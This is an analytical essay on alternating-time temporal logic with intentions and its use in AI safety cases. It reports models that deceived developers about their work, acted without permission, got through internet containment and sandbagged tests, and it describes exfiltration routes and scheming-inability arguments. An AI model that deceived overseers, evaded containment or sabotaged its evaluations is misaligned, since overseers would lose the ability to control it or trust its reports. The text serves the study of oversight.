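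These are individual demonstrations, not a systematic experiment, and they are weak evidence about how newer models would behave. The "apple" prompt is especially useful because it shows that GPT-4 didn't simply change its answer whenever the user mentioned a fruit. A more thorough study would include a control like this for every prompt and repeat each prompt many times.

### Does a changed answer reveal an intention?

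Taken literally, the definition implies that in the C-4 example GPT-4 intended the user to know how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new prompt mentioned C-4. If so, it resembled Louis, who didn't know whom he was running over, and it didn't intend to teach anybody to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. If so, it may have acted intentionally.

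We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee one outcome and change nothing else, but it also gave GPT-4 new information or changed its goal. Other prompts could have the same defect. For example, the news that an ambulance is coming might have changed GPT-4's answer by making the question sound less urgent. The method is less reliable with a language model because the description of the change is itself part of the input. In a video game, experimenters can move a coin without telling the program anything else.

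In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that words like "believes" and "intends" encourage people to treat programs as if they were human. One group studying lies by language models left intention out of its definition of lying because, in its view, nobody had clearly defined intention for these systems. Ward and colleagues reply that a definition we can test by observing behaviour solves this problem. It does if readers keep to the defined meaning. "GPT-4 intended the user to say 'banana'" then means that GPT-4's answers depended in a certain way on whether the user had said it, and implies nothing about what GPT-4 experienced.

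But the behavioural definition covers many systems. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold. If we guarantee that the room will be warm, it leaves the heating off, so by this definition it seems to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may apply to any system that adapts in this way, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 comes reasonably close because it adapts to many kinds of task, but admit that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model of their environment. Whether a thermostat counts may not matter much for predicting what a system will do, but blaming a system for what it intended would require a further condition that thermostats don't meet.

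Finding that a system didn't intend a harm wouldn't settle the question of blame either. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent, so someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it may not intend the passengers' deaths in their sense. Ashton's requirements count such near-certain side effects as indirectly intended.

Their definition also captures only part of what Bratman meant by intention. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. They argue that it still includes commitment, because the agent chooses a policy that also covers its later decisions. However, Bratman's planner can reconsider, and the commitment strategies that Rao and Georgeff describe are rules about when to do so. Suppose an AI system plans to ask for a release on Friday. Changing its prompt today may reveal what the plan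 is for, but we would have to see what the system does when circumstances change before Friday to learn how committed it is.

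## Ability and intention in one logic

ATL has no operator for what agents intend, and Rao and Georgeff's logic has none for what agents can guarantee whatever others do. A sentence such as "if the operator meant to approve, agent a could get the data out" needs both. In their 2005 paper, Jamroga and colleagues extend ATL to express both in a single formula, and call the result ATL+I, "ATL with intentions".

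### Marking the actions an agent may intend

For each agent a, ATL+I adds to the concurrent game structure a relation Iₐ that marks the actions a may intend to do in each state. If it marks one action, a intends that action. If it marks several, either we have only partial information about a's intentions or a chooses among the marked actions at random.

The ability formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is now true if C has a strategy that uses only marked actions and guarantees ψ as long as all other agents also take only marked actions. This assumes that agents do only what they intend.

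A second operator lets us suppose that an agent has a particular intention. The formula (strₐ σ)φ means "if a intended to follow strategy σ, φ would be true". To evaluate it, we erase a's marks, mark the actions that σ prescribes, and check φ. The other agents keep their marks, and every action stays in the model. A later supposition about the same agent replaces the earlier one, so (strₐ send)(strₐ hold)φ means the same as (strₐ hold)φ.

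One special strategy, *any*, marks every action open to the agent. If we suppose that all agents follow *any*, we get back the system without specific intentions. Jamroga and colleagues abbreviate this supposition as Ph, for "physical", and Ph⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ has the same truth value as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ in ordinary ATL. ("Physical" covers everything in the model except intentions, including rules such as the need for the operator's approval.)

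Checking an ATL+I formula takes about as long as checking an ATL formula. For each ability operator, the model checker ignores the transitions that involve unmarked actions and runs the usual ATL algorithm on the rest.

### The release example with intentions

The table shows what a and h can guarantee at q0 under different intentions:

| What they intend | a can get the data out | h can get it out | a and h together can get it out | a can keep it in | h can keep it in |
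|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing specific | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| h intends to approve | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| a intends to send | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| a intends to hold | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| a intends to send and h to approve | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If h intends to approve, a becomes able to release the data, because sending now leads to release on every remaining path. If a intends to hold, even the pair can't release it, although physically they could. One formula can express both halves of that sentence:

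> (strₐ hold)(not ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩X p and Ph⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩X p)

This resembles the disagreement between John and Ann about whether he is able to go to dinner. John judges his ability given his plan to see a movie, as with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ in ATL+I, while Ann lets his intention vary, as with Ph⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

In the last row, each agent intends a single action, so only one course of events remains. Every coalition, including the empty one, can then "guarantee" that the data goes out, and none can guarantee anything else. As we add intentions to the model, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ increasingly describes what will happen rather than what C could have done.

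### What fixing an intention does to an ability

The first four rows follow the general rule that narrowing the intentions of agents outside C can only increase what C can guarantee, while narrowing those of C's own members can only reduce it.

The rule follows from the definition of ability. If we erase some of the outsiders' marks, each of C's strategies keeps the same outcome paths or loses some. A strategy that succeeded on all the old paths still succeeds, and one that failed on some of them may now succeed on all that remain. If we instead erase some of the members' marks, C has fewer strategies to choose from. The remaining strategies have the same outcomes as before, so C gains no abilities, and it may lose the only strategy that worked.

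Both effects occur in the rocket example, which also involves cargo. The agents load the cargo if more of them try to load it than to unload it, unload it if the reverse is true, and leave it where it is if there is a tie. Agent 2 can't keep the cargo out of the rocket, because agents 1 and 3 can outnumber it by both loading. But if agent 3 intends to idle, agent 2 can keep the cargo out by unloading at every step, since agent 1 can then only tie. Agent 3's idling also means that agents 2 and 3 lose their joint ability to get the rocket to Paris.

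Similarly, van der Hoek and colleagues point out that agents 2 and 3 can't guarantee that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 can unload whenever agent 3 loads. If agent 1 commits to idling, they can guarantee it if agent 3 loads the cargo and refuels the rocket, and agent 2 flies the rocket and unloads the cargo.

Jamroga and colleagues state two principles that are limiting cases of the rule. The first is for the empty coalition. Every agent is outside it, so whatever is physically certain stays certain under any intentions. The second is that whatever can happen under some intentions can also happen physically, which follows because the coalition of all agents leaves no one outside.

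The rule applies only when we narrow an intention. If we instead replace h's intention to approve with an intention to block, a loses the ability to release the data. The rule covers goals about events, such as "the data goes out", but may fail for goals about abilities. If the goal is that a remain *unable* to release the data, narrowing h's intention down to *approve* defeats it.

An ability that depends on another agent's intention may also be hard to use. In matching pennies, player 1 can guarantee a match if player 2 intends to show heads, and also if player 2 intends to show tails, which is beta-effectivity again. The formula is true whether or not player 1 knows what player 2 intends, but player 1 needs that knowledge to know which side to show. Agent a doesn't have this problem, because sending is its only way to get the data out, whatever h intends.

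### Staying in London while able to leave

With Ph and *any*, we can say that agents keep doing one thing while they remain able to do the opposite. Suppose the rocket is in London with an empty tank, and agents 2 and 3 intend to idle at every step. If str₂₃ stands for a supposition about both of them, the following is true:

> (str₂₃ idle)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(rocket in London and (str₂₃ any)⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F rocket in Paris)

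The first supposition ensures that the rocket never leaves, because only agent 3 can refuel it. At each later moment, the second supposition cancels their intention to idle. Agent 3 could then refuel the rocket, and agent 2 could fly it to Paris. Agent 1 couldn't stop them by loading or unloading, because an attempt to move the rocket takes priority over both.

According to Jamroga and colleagues, a formula of this kind is not true in any model of a logic that represents a choice of strategy by deleting the other actions, because later suppositions cannot restore the deleted actions.

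### Commitments that delete the alternatives

In van der Hoek and colleagues' logic, the formula Cᵢ(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if agent i committed to strategy σ. They evaluate it by deleting every transition in which i departs from σ. This logic and ATL+I agree on formulas in which no agent changes its mind. In ATL+I, agent a can intend to hold and later intend to send, but in van der Hoek and colleagues' logic, a commitment to hold permanently rules out sending.

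Such commitments break the seemingly obvious principle that an agent can achieve exactly what would be true if it committed to one of its strategies. Van der Hoek and colleagues imagine an agent that will soon reach a state where it can either die or stay alive. In ordinary ATL, the agent can get to a state where it has this choice. But a strategy covers that state too, so an agent that commits to one has already settled whether it will die and no longer has the choice when it gets there.

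They argue that this fits game theory, in which players reason and choose complete strategies before the game starts, so that the play "is already settled before it begins". It fits people less well, since we often plan to be somewhere at noon and decide then what to do next.

In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga apply the idea to the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ itself. They begin with an agent a that can wait or take a shared resource, but loses access for ever after taking it once. In ordinary ATL, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X *has the resource* is true at the start, meaning that a can ensure it is always able to take the resource next. But a can do this only by waiting for ever and never having the resource.

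The formula is true because ATL lets an agent drop its strategy when we evaluate an ability operator nested inside another. If strategies are irrevocable, the formula is false, because an agent bound to wait can't take the resource. Ågotnes and colleagues compare revocable strategies to plans that an agent merely intends to carry out. They suggest irrevocable strategies for modelling controllers, since a controller built into a machine is a fixed strategy.

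Irrevocable strategies make memory matter even in simple formulas. An agent with memory can choose the strategy "wait once, then take the resource", but a memoryless agent that waits in a state must wait there every time. Irrevocable strategies also make it harder to check whether a formula is true, which Ågotnes and colleagues prove is NP-hard. The program has to find one strategy that also suits all the ability claims inside the formula. Checking Cᵢ(σ, φ) is easier because the formula already names the strategy.

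Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, also describe a less rigid option, introduced by other researchers in 2009, in which a strategy stays in force until the agent replaces it or a special operator releases the agent from it. In their example, as in the release example, a missile flies only if Alice and Bob both choose to fire at the same moment. Alice has a strategy that, while it stays in force, makes Bob able to fire the missile. In ordinary ATL she can't give Bob this ability, because he can't rely on her to keep to her strategy. ATL+I can express the same dependence, but only by naming Alice's strategy, as in (str_Alice fire)⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩X *fired*.

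Alice and Bob can also follow a strategy of never firing while always being able to fire at the next step if released from it. Keeping intention separate from ability therefore requires some way to undo a choice within the formula, but not ATL+I in particular.

### From intended actions to intended results

So far, intentions in ATL+I have concerned actions. Jamroga and colleagues write Intₐσ if the actions marked for a in the current state are exactly those that σ prescribes. They also want to express what an agent intends to bring about, and define it using the marks:

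> Goal_C ψ is true if and only if
> (1) C's intended strategy guarantees ψ, whatever the other agents do, and
> (2) ψ is not physically inevitable.

Part 2 of the definition excludes results that would happen anyway, so an agent doesn't have the goal that the sun will rise, whereas in Cohen and Levesque's system it would. The definition has the same structure as STIT's deliberative operator, but with an intended strategy in place of an actual choice.

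The release example gives some strange answers:

| Case | What the definition implies |
|---|---|
| a sends because it wants the data out, and h may block | a doesn't have release as a goal |
| a holds to save computing time | a has the goal of keeping the data in |
| a sends to test the check, expecting a block, and h intends to approve | a and h have release as a joint goal |

In the first case, a is trying to get the data out and may fail. Part 1 doesn't allow this, because h could still block. If ψ is not itself about abilities, it follows that any agent with ψ as a goal is physically able to guarantee ψ, since its intended strategy is one that works. An agent can still have an ability without the corresponding goal. Requiring agents to be able to guarantee their goals seems wrong for agent a, and also for most job applicants, who aim to get a job but can't guarantee that they will.

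The second case has a counterpart in the rocket example. Agent 3 intends to idle, so the rocket never leaves London, and Jamroga and colleagues conclude that agent 3 has the goal of keeping it there for ever. They call this strategy "lazy", but a lazy agent may not care where the rocket is. The third case arises because they define a coalition's intentions as the combined intentions of its members. The members need not know of each other's intentions or share an aim, as they would have to for Herzig and Lorini's joint goals.

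Side effects also count as goals. If fillings hurt on every path in the model, a patient who intends to have one has pain as a goal, provided she could have stayed at home. Jamroga and colleagues call their definition "somewhat preliminary" because it doesn't fully deal with unwelcome but inevitable consequences of what an agent intends to do, which they leave to future work.

If we tried to fix the first case by requiring only that the intended strategy *could* lead to ψ, agent a would have both release and a block as goals, because sending can lead to either.

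The marks don't contain enough information to determine an agent's goals. An agent that sends because it wants the data to be public and an agent that sends to test the operator's check have the same marks, so any definition that uses only the marks must give them the same goals. To tell them apart, the model must include something else, such as what each agent prefers or what it would do if the data were already public. The objections therefore apply to Goal but not to Int, and the results about how intentions change abilities use only intended actions.

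### Nash equilibrium as a formula

The marks also don't explain why an agent has its intentions. Jamroga and colleagues treat this as a separate question, first working out what follows from an intention and then asking which intentions would be rational. The second step requires preferences, which they add as letters of the form "uₐ ≥ v", meaning that the current state is worth at least v to agent a.

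Ability operators alone aren't enough to pick out a rational choice. Van der Hoek and colleagues show this with a game in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose the same one, one person gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the concert determines who gets which. If they choose differently, both get 0. Either choice guarantees a person only 0, so comparing guarantees gives no reason to prefer one concert. But a person who expects the other to choose Bach has a good reason to choose Bach too.

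We can express this in ATL+I by supposing what the others intend before asking what the agent can guarantee. Let σ assign a strategy to every agent, and start from a model with every action marked. Agent a's part of σ is a best response if, for every value v,

> (str_others σ)(if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩T(uₐ ≥ v), then (strₐ σ)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩T(uₐ ≥ v))

where T is a temporal operator such as X or F. So if the others follow σ, a can't guarantee itself more than it gets by following σ too. Fixing the others' strategies may give a new abilities, and a best response makes the most of them. The assignment σ is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's part of it is a best response. To predict what happens if the agents play a particular equilibrium σ, we check whether ψ is certain when all of them follow σ.

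We can do this for the release example. Suppose an agent values getting what it wants at 1 and anything else at 0.

| Actions | Both want the data out | a wants it out, h wants it in |
|---|---|---|
| send, approve (out) | equilibrium | no, h would rather block |
| send, block (in) | no, h would rather approve | equilibrium |
| hold, approve (in) | no, a would rather send | no, a would rather send |
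| hold, block (in) | equilibrium | equilibrium |

If the agents want opposite things, the data stays in at both equilibria, so we can predict the result without knowing which one they play. If both want the data out, there are two equilibria with different results. In one of them, a holds and h blocks, and neither gains by changing alone, although both would gain by changing together. So, as with the core, the agents' powers and preferences may not determine the result.

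The prediction also depends on which moments matter to the agents. In a version of the rocket example with preferences, agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 once the cargo is in Paris. Agent 2 gets 1 until the cargo leaves London and −3 afterwards. Agent 3 likes a full tank and dislikes having cargo on board. Suppose the cargo is in the rocket in London and the tank is full.

Idling forever is an equilibrium for the three agents when each cares about the value it can keep at *every* moment. The cargo isn't in Paris now, so agent 1 can't have it there at every moment, and the other two can't improve on the value they have now. But if agents care about the best value they are sure to reach at *some* moment, agent 1 would do better to fly to Paris and unload the cargo.

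In ATL+I, we can test whether strategies form an equilibrium only if the formula names them. Jamroga and colleagues would also like to express "if these agents play any rational strategy, ψ will happen", but their language can't quantify over strategies in this way. In a small model such as the release example, we can go through the strategies one by one, as in the table.

### Guarantees that a rational agent would consider

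*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) adds preferences to the model by ranking possible courses of events, and uses them to limit which strategies count towards an ability. One strategy dominates another if it leads to a strictly better result for the agent whatever the others do. A coalition has the *rational* capability to guarantee ψ if it can do so with a joint strategy in which no member uses a dominated strategy. In the paper's example of two vehicles at a crossing, a vehicle has the rational capability to avoid a crash in the next step, but not to guarantee that it will eventually get across.

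Rational capability implies ordinary ability, because a strategy that passes the extra test still guarantees the result. The converse fails, because the only strategies that guarantee a result may be dominated. This agrees with the rule for intentions, since ruling out some of an agent's own strategies can only reduce what it is able to do. A rational capability still guarantees the result whatever the other agents do, even if they act irrationally, whereas a Nash equilibrium supports a prediction only if the others play their equilibrium strategies.

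Li and colleagues chose this weak standard of rationality because it doesn't require an agent to work out what the others will do. In the release example, the standard rules out very little. If a wants the data out and cares about nothing else, sending is better than holding when h approves but no better when h blocks. Sending therefore doesn't dominate holding, and a still has the rational capability to keep the data in. If a also prefers having a request blocked to never sending one, sending is better whatever h does. Agent a then loses the rational capability but keeps the ordinary ability, because it can still hold.

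## What an AI system's ability or inability establishes when its intentions are unknown

ATL+I lets us work out what follows from an agent's intentions once we know them. In the release example, the data owner may know the release rule and agent a's permissions, but not what a is trying to do. She could investigate its intentions or look for a conclusion about its abilities that holds whatever it intends.

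### The argument from inability

The argument for assessing ability separately has two premises:

1. An AI system's intentions are hard to verify, and they can change.
2. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p, "a can guarantee that the data eventually gets out", covers every strategy open to a, including those that a has no intention of using.

It follows that if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false, it stays false even if we have misjudged a's intentions or they change tomorrow.

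Recent experience supports the first premise. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which the AI developer Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. In OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These tests measured behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of intention, but they show that a system's dispositions can get worse from one version to the next.

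The second premise follows from the definition of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩. However, "every strategy open to a" means every strategy in the model, so the argument applies to a real system only if the model includes everything the system can do.

If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false, a cannot guarantee a release, whatever it intends, but a release may still happen.

### Four questions about a release

To find out how much the owner learns from a's inability, we can ask four separate questions at q0, where a request is pending:

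| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a force a release? | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | no, because h may block |
| Can a release happen at all? | ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F p | yes, if a sends and h approves |
| Can h prevent a release? | ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G not-p | yes, by blocking |
| Will a release happen, given present intentions? | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F p, with the intended actions marked | depends on the intentions |

The first three are ordinary ATL formulas (in ATL+I, each needs Ph in front), so their answers can't change when a's aims do.

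For the last question, we keep the marks. As before, a release is certain only if a intends to send and h intends to approve. If a intends to send and we know nothing about h's intentions, a release may or may not happen in the model.

An owner who asks only the first question gets a reassuring answer even if *a* sends the data at every opportunity and *h* approves everything. She learns more from the third question, because its answer identifies something *h* can do to keep the data from being sent.

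But *block* is a guarantee only while h chooses it, so the owner now relies on h's conduct rather than on a's intentions. This is often an improvement, since she can train an operator, write down a rule and check the records. However, Barrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that human reviewers get tired of alerts, work under time pressure and trust automated output too readily. An AI system may also produce more output than people can realistically review, or output that manipulates them.

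### When a can't force a release and h can't prevent one

In the release example, a can't force a release and h can prevent one, but the second fact doesn't follow from the first. Alur and colleagues nonetheless make this inference in the introduction to their paper on ATL, where they explain a formula meaning "the other agents can guarantee φ" as "a cannot violate φ on its own". A later example in the same paper shows that one such claim can be true when the other is false.

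A small change to the release example shows why the inference fails. Suppose data can leave through an email gateway or a file server. In each round, a tries one of them or holds. At the same time, h shuts one of them down without seeing a's choice.

| | h shuts the gateway | h shuts the server |
|---|---|---|
| **a tries the gateway** | data stays in | data goes out |
| **a tries the server** | data goes out | data stays in |
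| **a holds** | data stays in | data stays in |

The first two rows are matching pennies again, and holding never leads to a release, so a can't force a release and h can't prevent one.

If a may try again after every failure, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is still false, because h could guess right every time. But if a picks an exit at random each round, it has a one-half chance of success per round whatever h does, so the data gets out within ten rounds with a probability of about 99.9%. The fact that a can't force a release is therefore almost no safeguard in this system.

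The converse holds by superadditivity, so if the other agents can prevent an outcome, the AI system can't force it. When agents act simultaneously, evidence that the others can prevent an outcome is therefore stronger than evidence that the AI system can't force it. If h could see which exit a had chosen before shutting one, h could prevent every release.

### Luck and cooperation

An agent that can't guarantee an outcome may still get it by luck or with help. The argument from inability is consistent with this, but the owner needs to ask about more than what the agent can do alone.

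To account for help from others, we can test larger coalitions. If a client might work with a to get the data, we check ⟨⟨a,client⟩⟩F p. If we can't rule out help from anybody, we have to check whether a release is possible at all.

We need probabilities to account for success by luck. In the example with two exits, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥0.5 X p is true if a can choose at random, and this formula gives a much better warning than the plain ability formula. In the original example, however, a cannot guarantee any probability of release above zero, because h might block every request. A release may still be likely if h is lenient, so we also have to estimate how h behaves.

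### Actions missing from the model

Suppose that a can also write to a log file that outsiders can read, and that the modeller overlooked this. Copying the data into the log releases it whatever h does. Adding this action gives the release table a third row:

| | h approves | h blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **a sends** | data goes out | data stays in |
| **a holds** | data stays in | data stays in |
| **a copies to the log** | data goes out | data goes out |

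Now a can force a release and h can't prevent one, so both of the reassuring answers were wrong.

In general, adding actions for a can only increase what a can force and reduce what the others can. The old rows don't change, so a keeps every guarantee it had. Each column gets an extra cell, so a column that guaranteed a result for h may no longer do so. (As with intentions, this rule covers goals about events and may fail for goals about abilities.) So if we discover that a has more actions, a finding that it *can* do something still holds, but a finding that it *can't* may not.

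Leaving out some of h's actions has the opposite effect. To show that a can't force a release, or that h can prevent one, a modeller should therefore include every action that a might have, but only those that h certainly has. To show that a release can't happen at all, she should include every action that either agent might have. She can also assume that a has full information. For goals about events, this may overestimate what a can force but can't underestimate it.

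Developers sometimes overlook actions that a system can take. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now looks for such gaps by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents from which they should be isolated. Each success adds an action to the list of what the models can do, but a failure doesn't prove that the list is complete.

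A modeller can also overlook a whole route to harm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and objected that it left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate this research before automating it fully. A system might therefore contribute to the harm even if it has been correctly found unable to do all of the research.

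### Means acquired later

A system that lacks the means to do something now may get them later. If the model includes the steps by which it could get them, a claim about what the system can "eventually" bring about already includes this possibility.

Suppose a can issue itself an access key in one step and then release the data without h's approval, and h can't stop either step. At the start, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false because nothing a does guarantees a release in the next state. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true because a can get the key first and then release the data. Checking only the next state would therefore miss a's ability to release the data without approval.

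"Eventually" doesn't cover changes to the model. If a's developer gives it a new tool or trains it further, a may have actions that weren't available in any state of the old structure. The old result is still correct for that structure, but the owner needs a new analysis.

### A system trained never to intend a release

Suppose that training has made the system a never form an intention to send. Is a then unable to send, or only unwilling? The case resembles Lehrer's example of a man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. The answer matters in practice to the owner, because if a is unable to send, she needn't worry about its intentions.

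A good test of ability is whether a system would succeed if only its intentions changed. If it would perform the task correctly after a little more training, it already had the ability, and the training changed its inclinations. If it would have to learn the task almost from scratch, it lacked the ability before. Many real cases will fall in between, so it may be more useful to report how much training was needed than to give a yes or no answer.

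In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* discussed a new model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download. Guardrails such as refusing harmful requests are trivial to remove from such a model. The article still judged that the model was probably not dangerous, because it probably wasn't capable enough. If that is right, the model would be unable to cause serious harm even without its refusals. For a more capable model, the refusals would be the only protection, and someone could easily remove them.

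The owner of *a* should keep *send* in the model and record the effect of training as an intention to hold, even if she keeps the weights secure and forbids further training. If *a* then never sends on any input it receives, she gets the result she wants, and it may seem pedantic to deny that *a* is unable to send. But she can know this result in advance only if she knows how *a* will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. That is evidence about *a*'s dispositions, with all the uncertainty that the argument from inability was supposed to avoid.

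### Systems with dangerous abilities

If we judged AI systems by ability alone, we would have to reject almost every useful one. An assistant that can send emails can email a secret to the wrong person. If the owner lets agent a release data without approval because checking each request takes too long, then a can force a release, and the same ability makes it useful to her.

In that case, the only reassuring answer left is that a doesn't intend a release it shouldn't make, which answers the fourth question. The case for using such a system must therefore rest partly on what it intends.

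Ability still matters, because we assess it separately for each outcome. The owner can let system a release monthly summaries but require approval for individual records. She then has to rely on its intentions for the summaries but not for the records. Limiting what a system can force reduces the number of outcomes for which she has to trust it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a more general argument for restricting ability. It proposes evolving limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Under this proposal, developers would still have many systems that could do serious damage, so the systems' intentions would still matter.

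### Inability arguments in safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a safety case may contain. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. A control argument is that it couldn't cause one given the safeguards around it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could cause one but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

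We can express the first three in ATL+I for the release example. We start with every action marked, and let s be the rule that h actually follows and t the strategy that a actually follows:

| Argument | What it has to establish | Does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| inability | (strₕ approve)⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false | no, because a can send |
| control | (strₕ s)⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false | yes, if h's rule is to block |
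| trustworthiness | (strₐ t)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not-p is true | yes, if a's strategy is to hold |

"Inability" therefore has a stricter meaning in safety cases than in ATL. In plain ATL, a is already unable to release the data, because h might block the release. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), an inability argument has to show that the system would fail even if no humans tried to stop it. A system that can't force an outcome when nobody resists also can't force it when somebody might, but the converse is false, as the first row of the table shows.

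Clymer and colleagues also describe how developers can support an inability argument. Testers list the strategies by which users or the system could cause harm if nothing restricted them. They then design simpler proxy tasks that the system would have to master to carry out those strategies, and train it on them. If the system still fails, this is evidence of inability, provided that the training would have brought out the ability if it existed. The developers must also argue that the system will remain unable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the testers can find strategies about as well as the users and systems of concern. Clymer and colleagues consider this last condition hard to justify because users may combine the system with other software in ways that no tester has tried.

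The training matters because a system that doesn't try can produce the same test results as one that can't succeed. Whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true doesn't depend on a's intentions, but test results may, so developers can't ignore intentions altogether when they gather evidence of inability.

Google DeepMind published a prominent inability argument in 2025. It concerned scheming by the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning that the model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. As Barrett and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument has two steps:

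1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that it lacks one or the other.

This avoids the harder task of proving that the model has good intentions. But Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks both abilities in the settings that matter. The test results moderately supported the narrower claim that the model didn't reliably display the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks.

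They also challenged the first step with two accidents. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The accidents show that a single change by somebody with the right access can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. They don't show how easily a scheming model would succeed, since nobody was scheming in either case. But a model with that access might not need exceptional stealth to make such a change on purpose.

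Barrett and colleagues also found it unclear which system the argument covered. "The model" could mean Gemini alone, or Gemini with tools and a long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. In a concurrent game structure, these choices determine which actions the system has, so they could change the answer. It was also unclear how long the argument would remain valid. The argument depends on the model lacking situational awareness, among other abilities, but the developer is working to add it because it makes a product more useful.

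Barrett and colleagues applied the standards appropriate for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make one. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field and not to DeepMind in particular.

In a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it lacked the abilities needed for complex sabotage. Anthropic didn't consider these two claims sufficient, and also examined particular routes to harm. METR disagreed with part of the reasoning but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

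Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) uses a claim about inability to support a claim about intention. The company argues that its tests found no coherent dangerous goals, and that the model wasn't able to undermine those tests. If the model was able to undermine them, the results are much weaker evidence about its intentions, because a model that could fake good results might have goals that the tests missed.

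Such claims get harder to support as models improve. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests are now too easy for its models. When a model already does as well as possible on a test, the test can't provide evidence of what the model is unable to do.

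In 2024, Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness. OpenAI's recent plans fit this prediction, because the safeguards they rely on don't require the model to be incapable of harm. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage and rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

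By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its procedures. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring, and it runs that training without live internet access. When it deploys a model more widely, it has to give the model more access, and alignment and the remaining controls matter more.

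## Measuring ability and propensity in AI systems

Anyone who argues that a real AI system can't do something, or doesn't intend to, needs evidence from tests. A test shows only what the system did under certain conditions, and that behavior depends on both what it can do and what it is trying to do.

Suppose the data owner builds a simulated version of the release example in which the operator approves every request, and instructs agent a to get the data out. If a does so in run after run, it is able to, at least in this setting. If it doesn't, there are several possible explanations:

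- It is unable to do the task.
- The elicitation was poor, and a would have succeeded with a clearer prompt, better tools or more time.
- It refused, or it failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
- The test was faulty, for example because the program that marks the answers misread a correct one.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as insufficient to diagnose a missing capability, since a random slip or an ambiguous question can also cause a failure. It groups similar test items and defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across a group. This removes accidental failures, but it does not distinguish a system that always holds back from one that can't do the task, because both fail consistently.

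A single success can be an accident, so *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task only if its probability of solving the task reaches a threshold. Jaster's success rate covers only situations in which the person intends to succeed, but this probability covers all of the model's answers, so a refusal lowers it as much as a failure from ignorance does.

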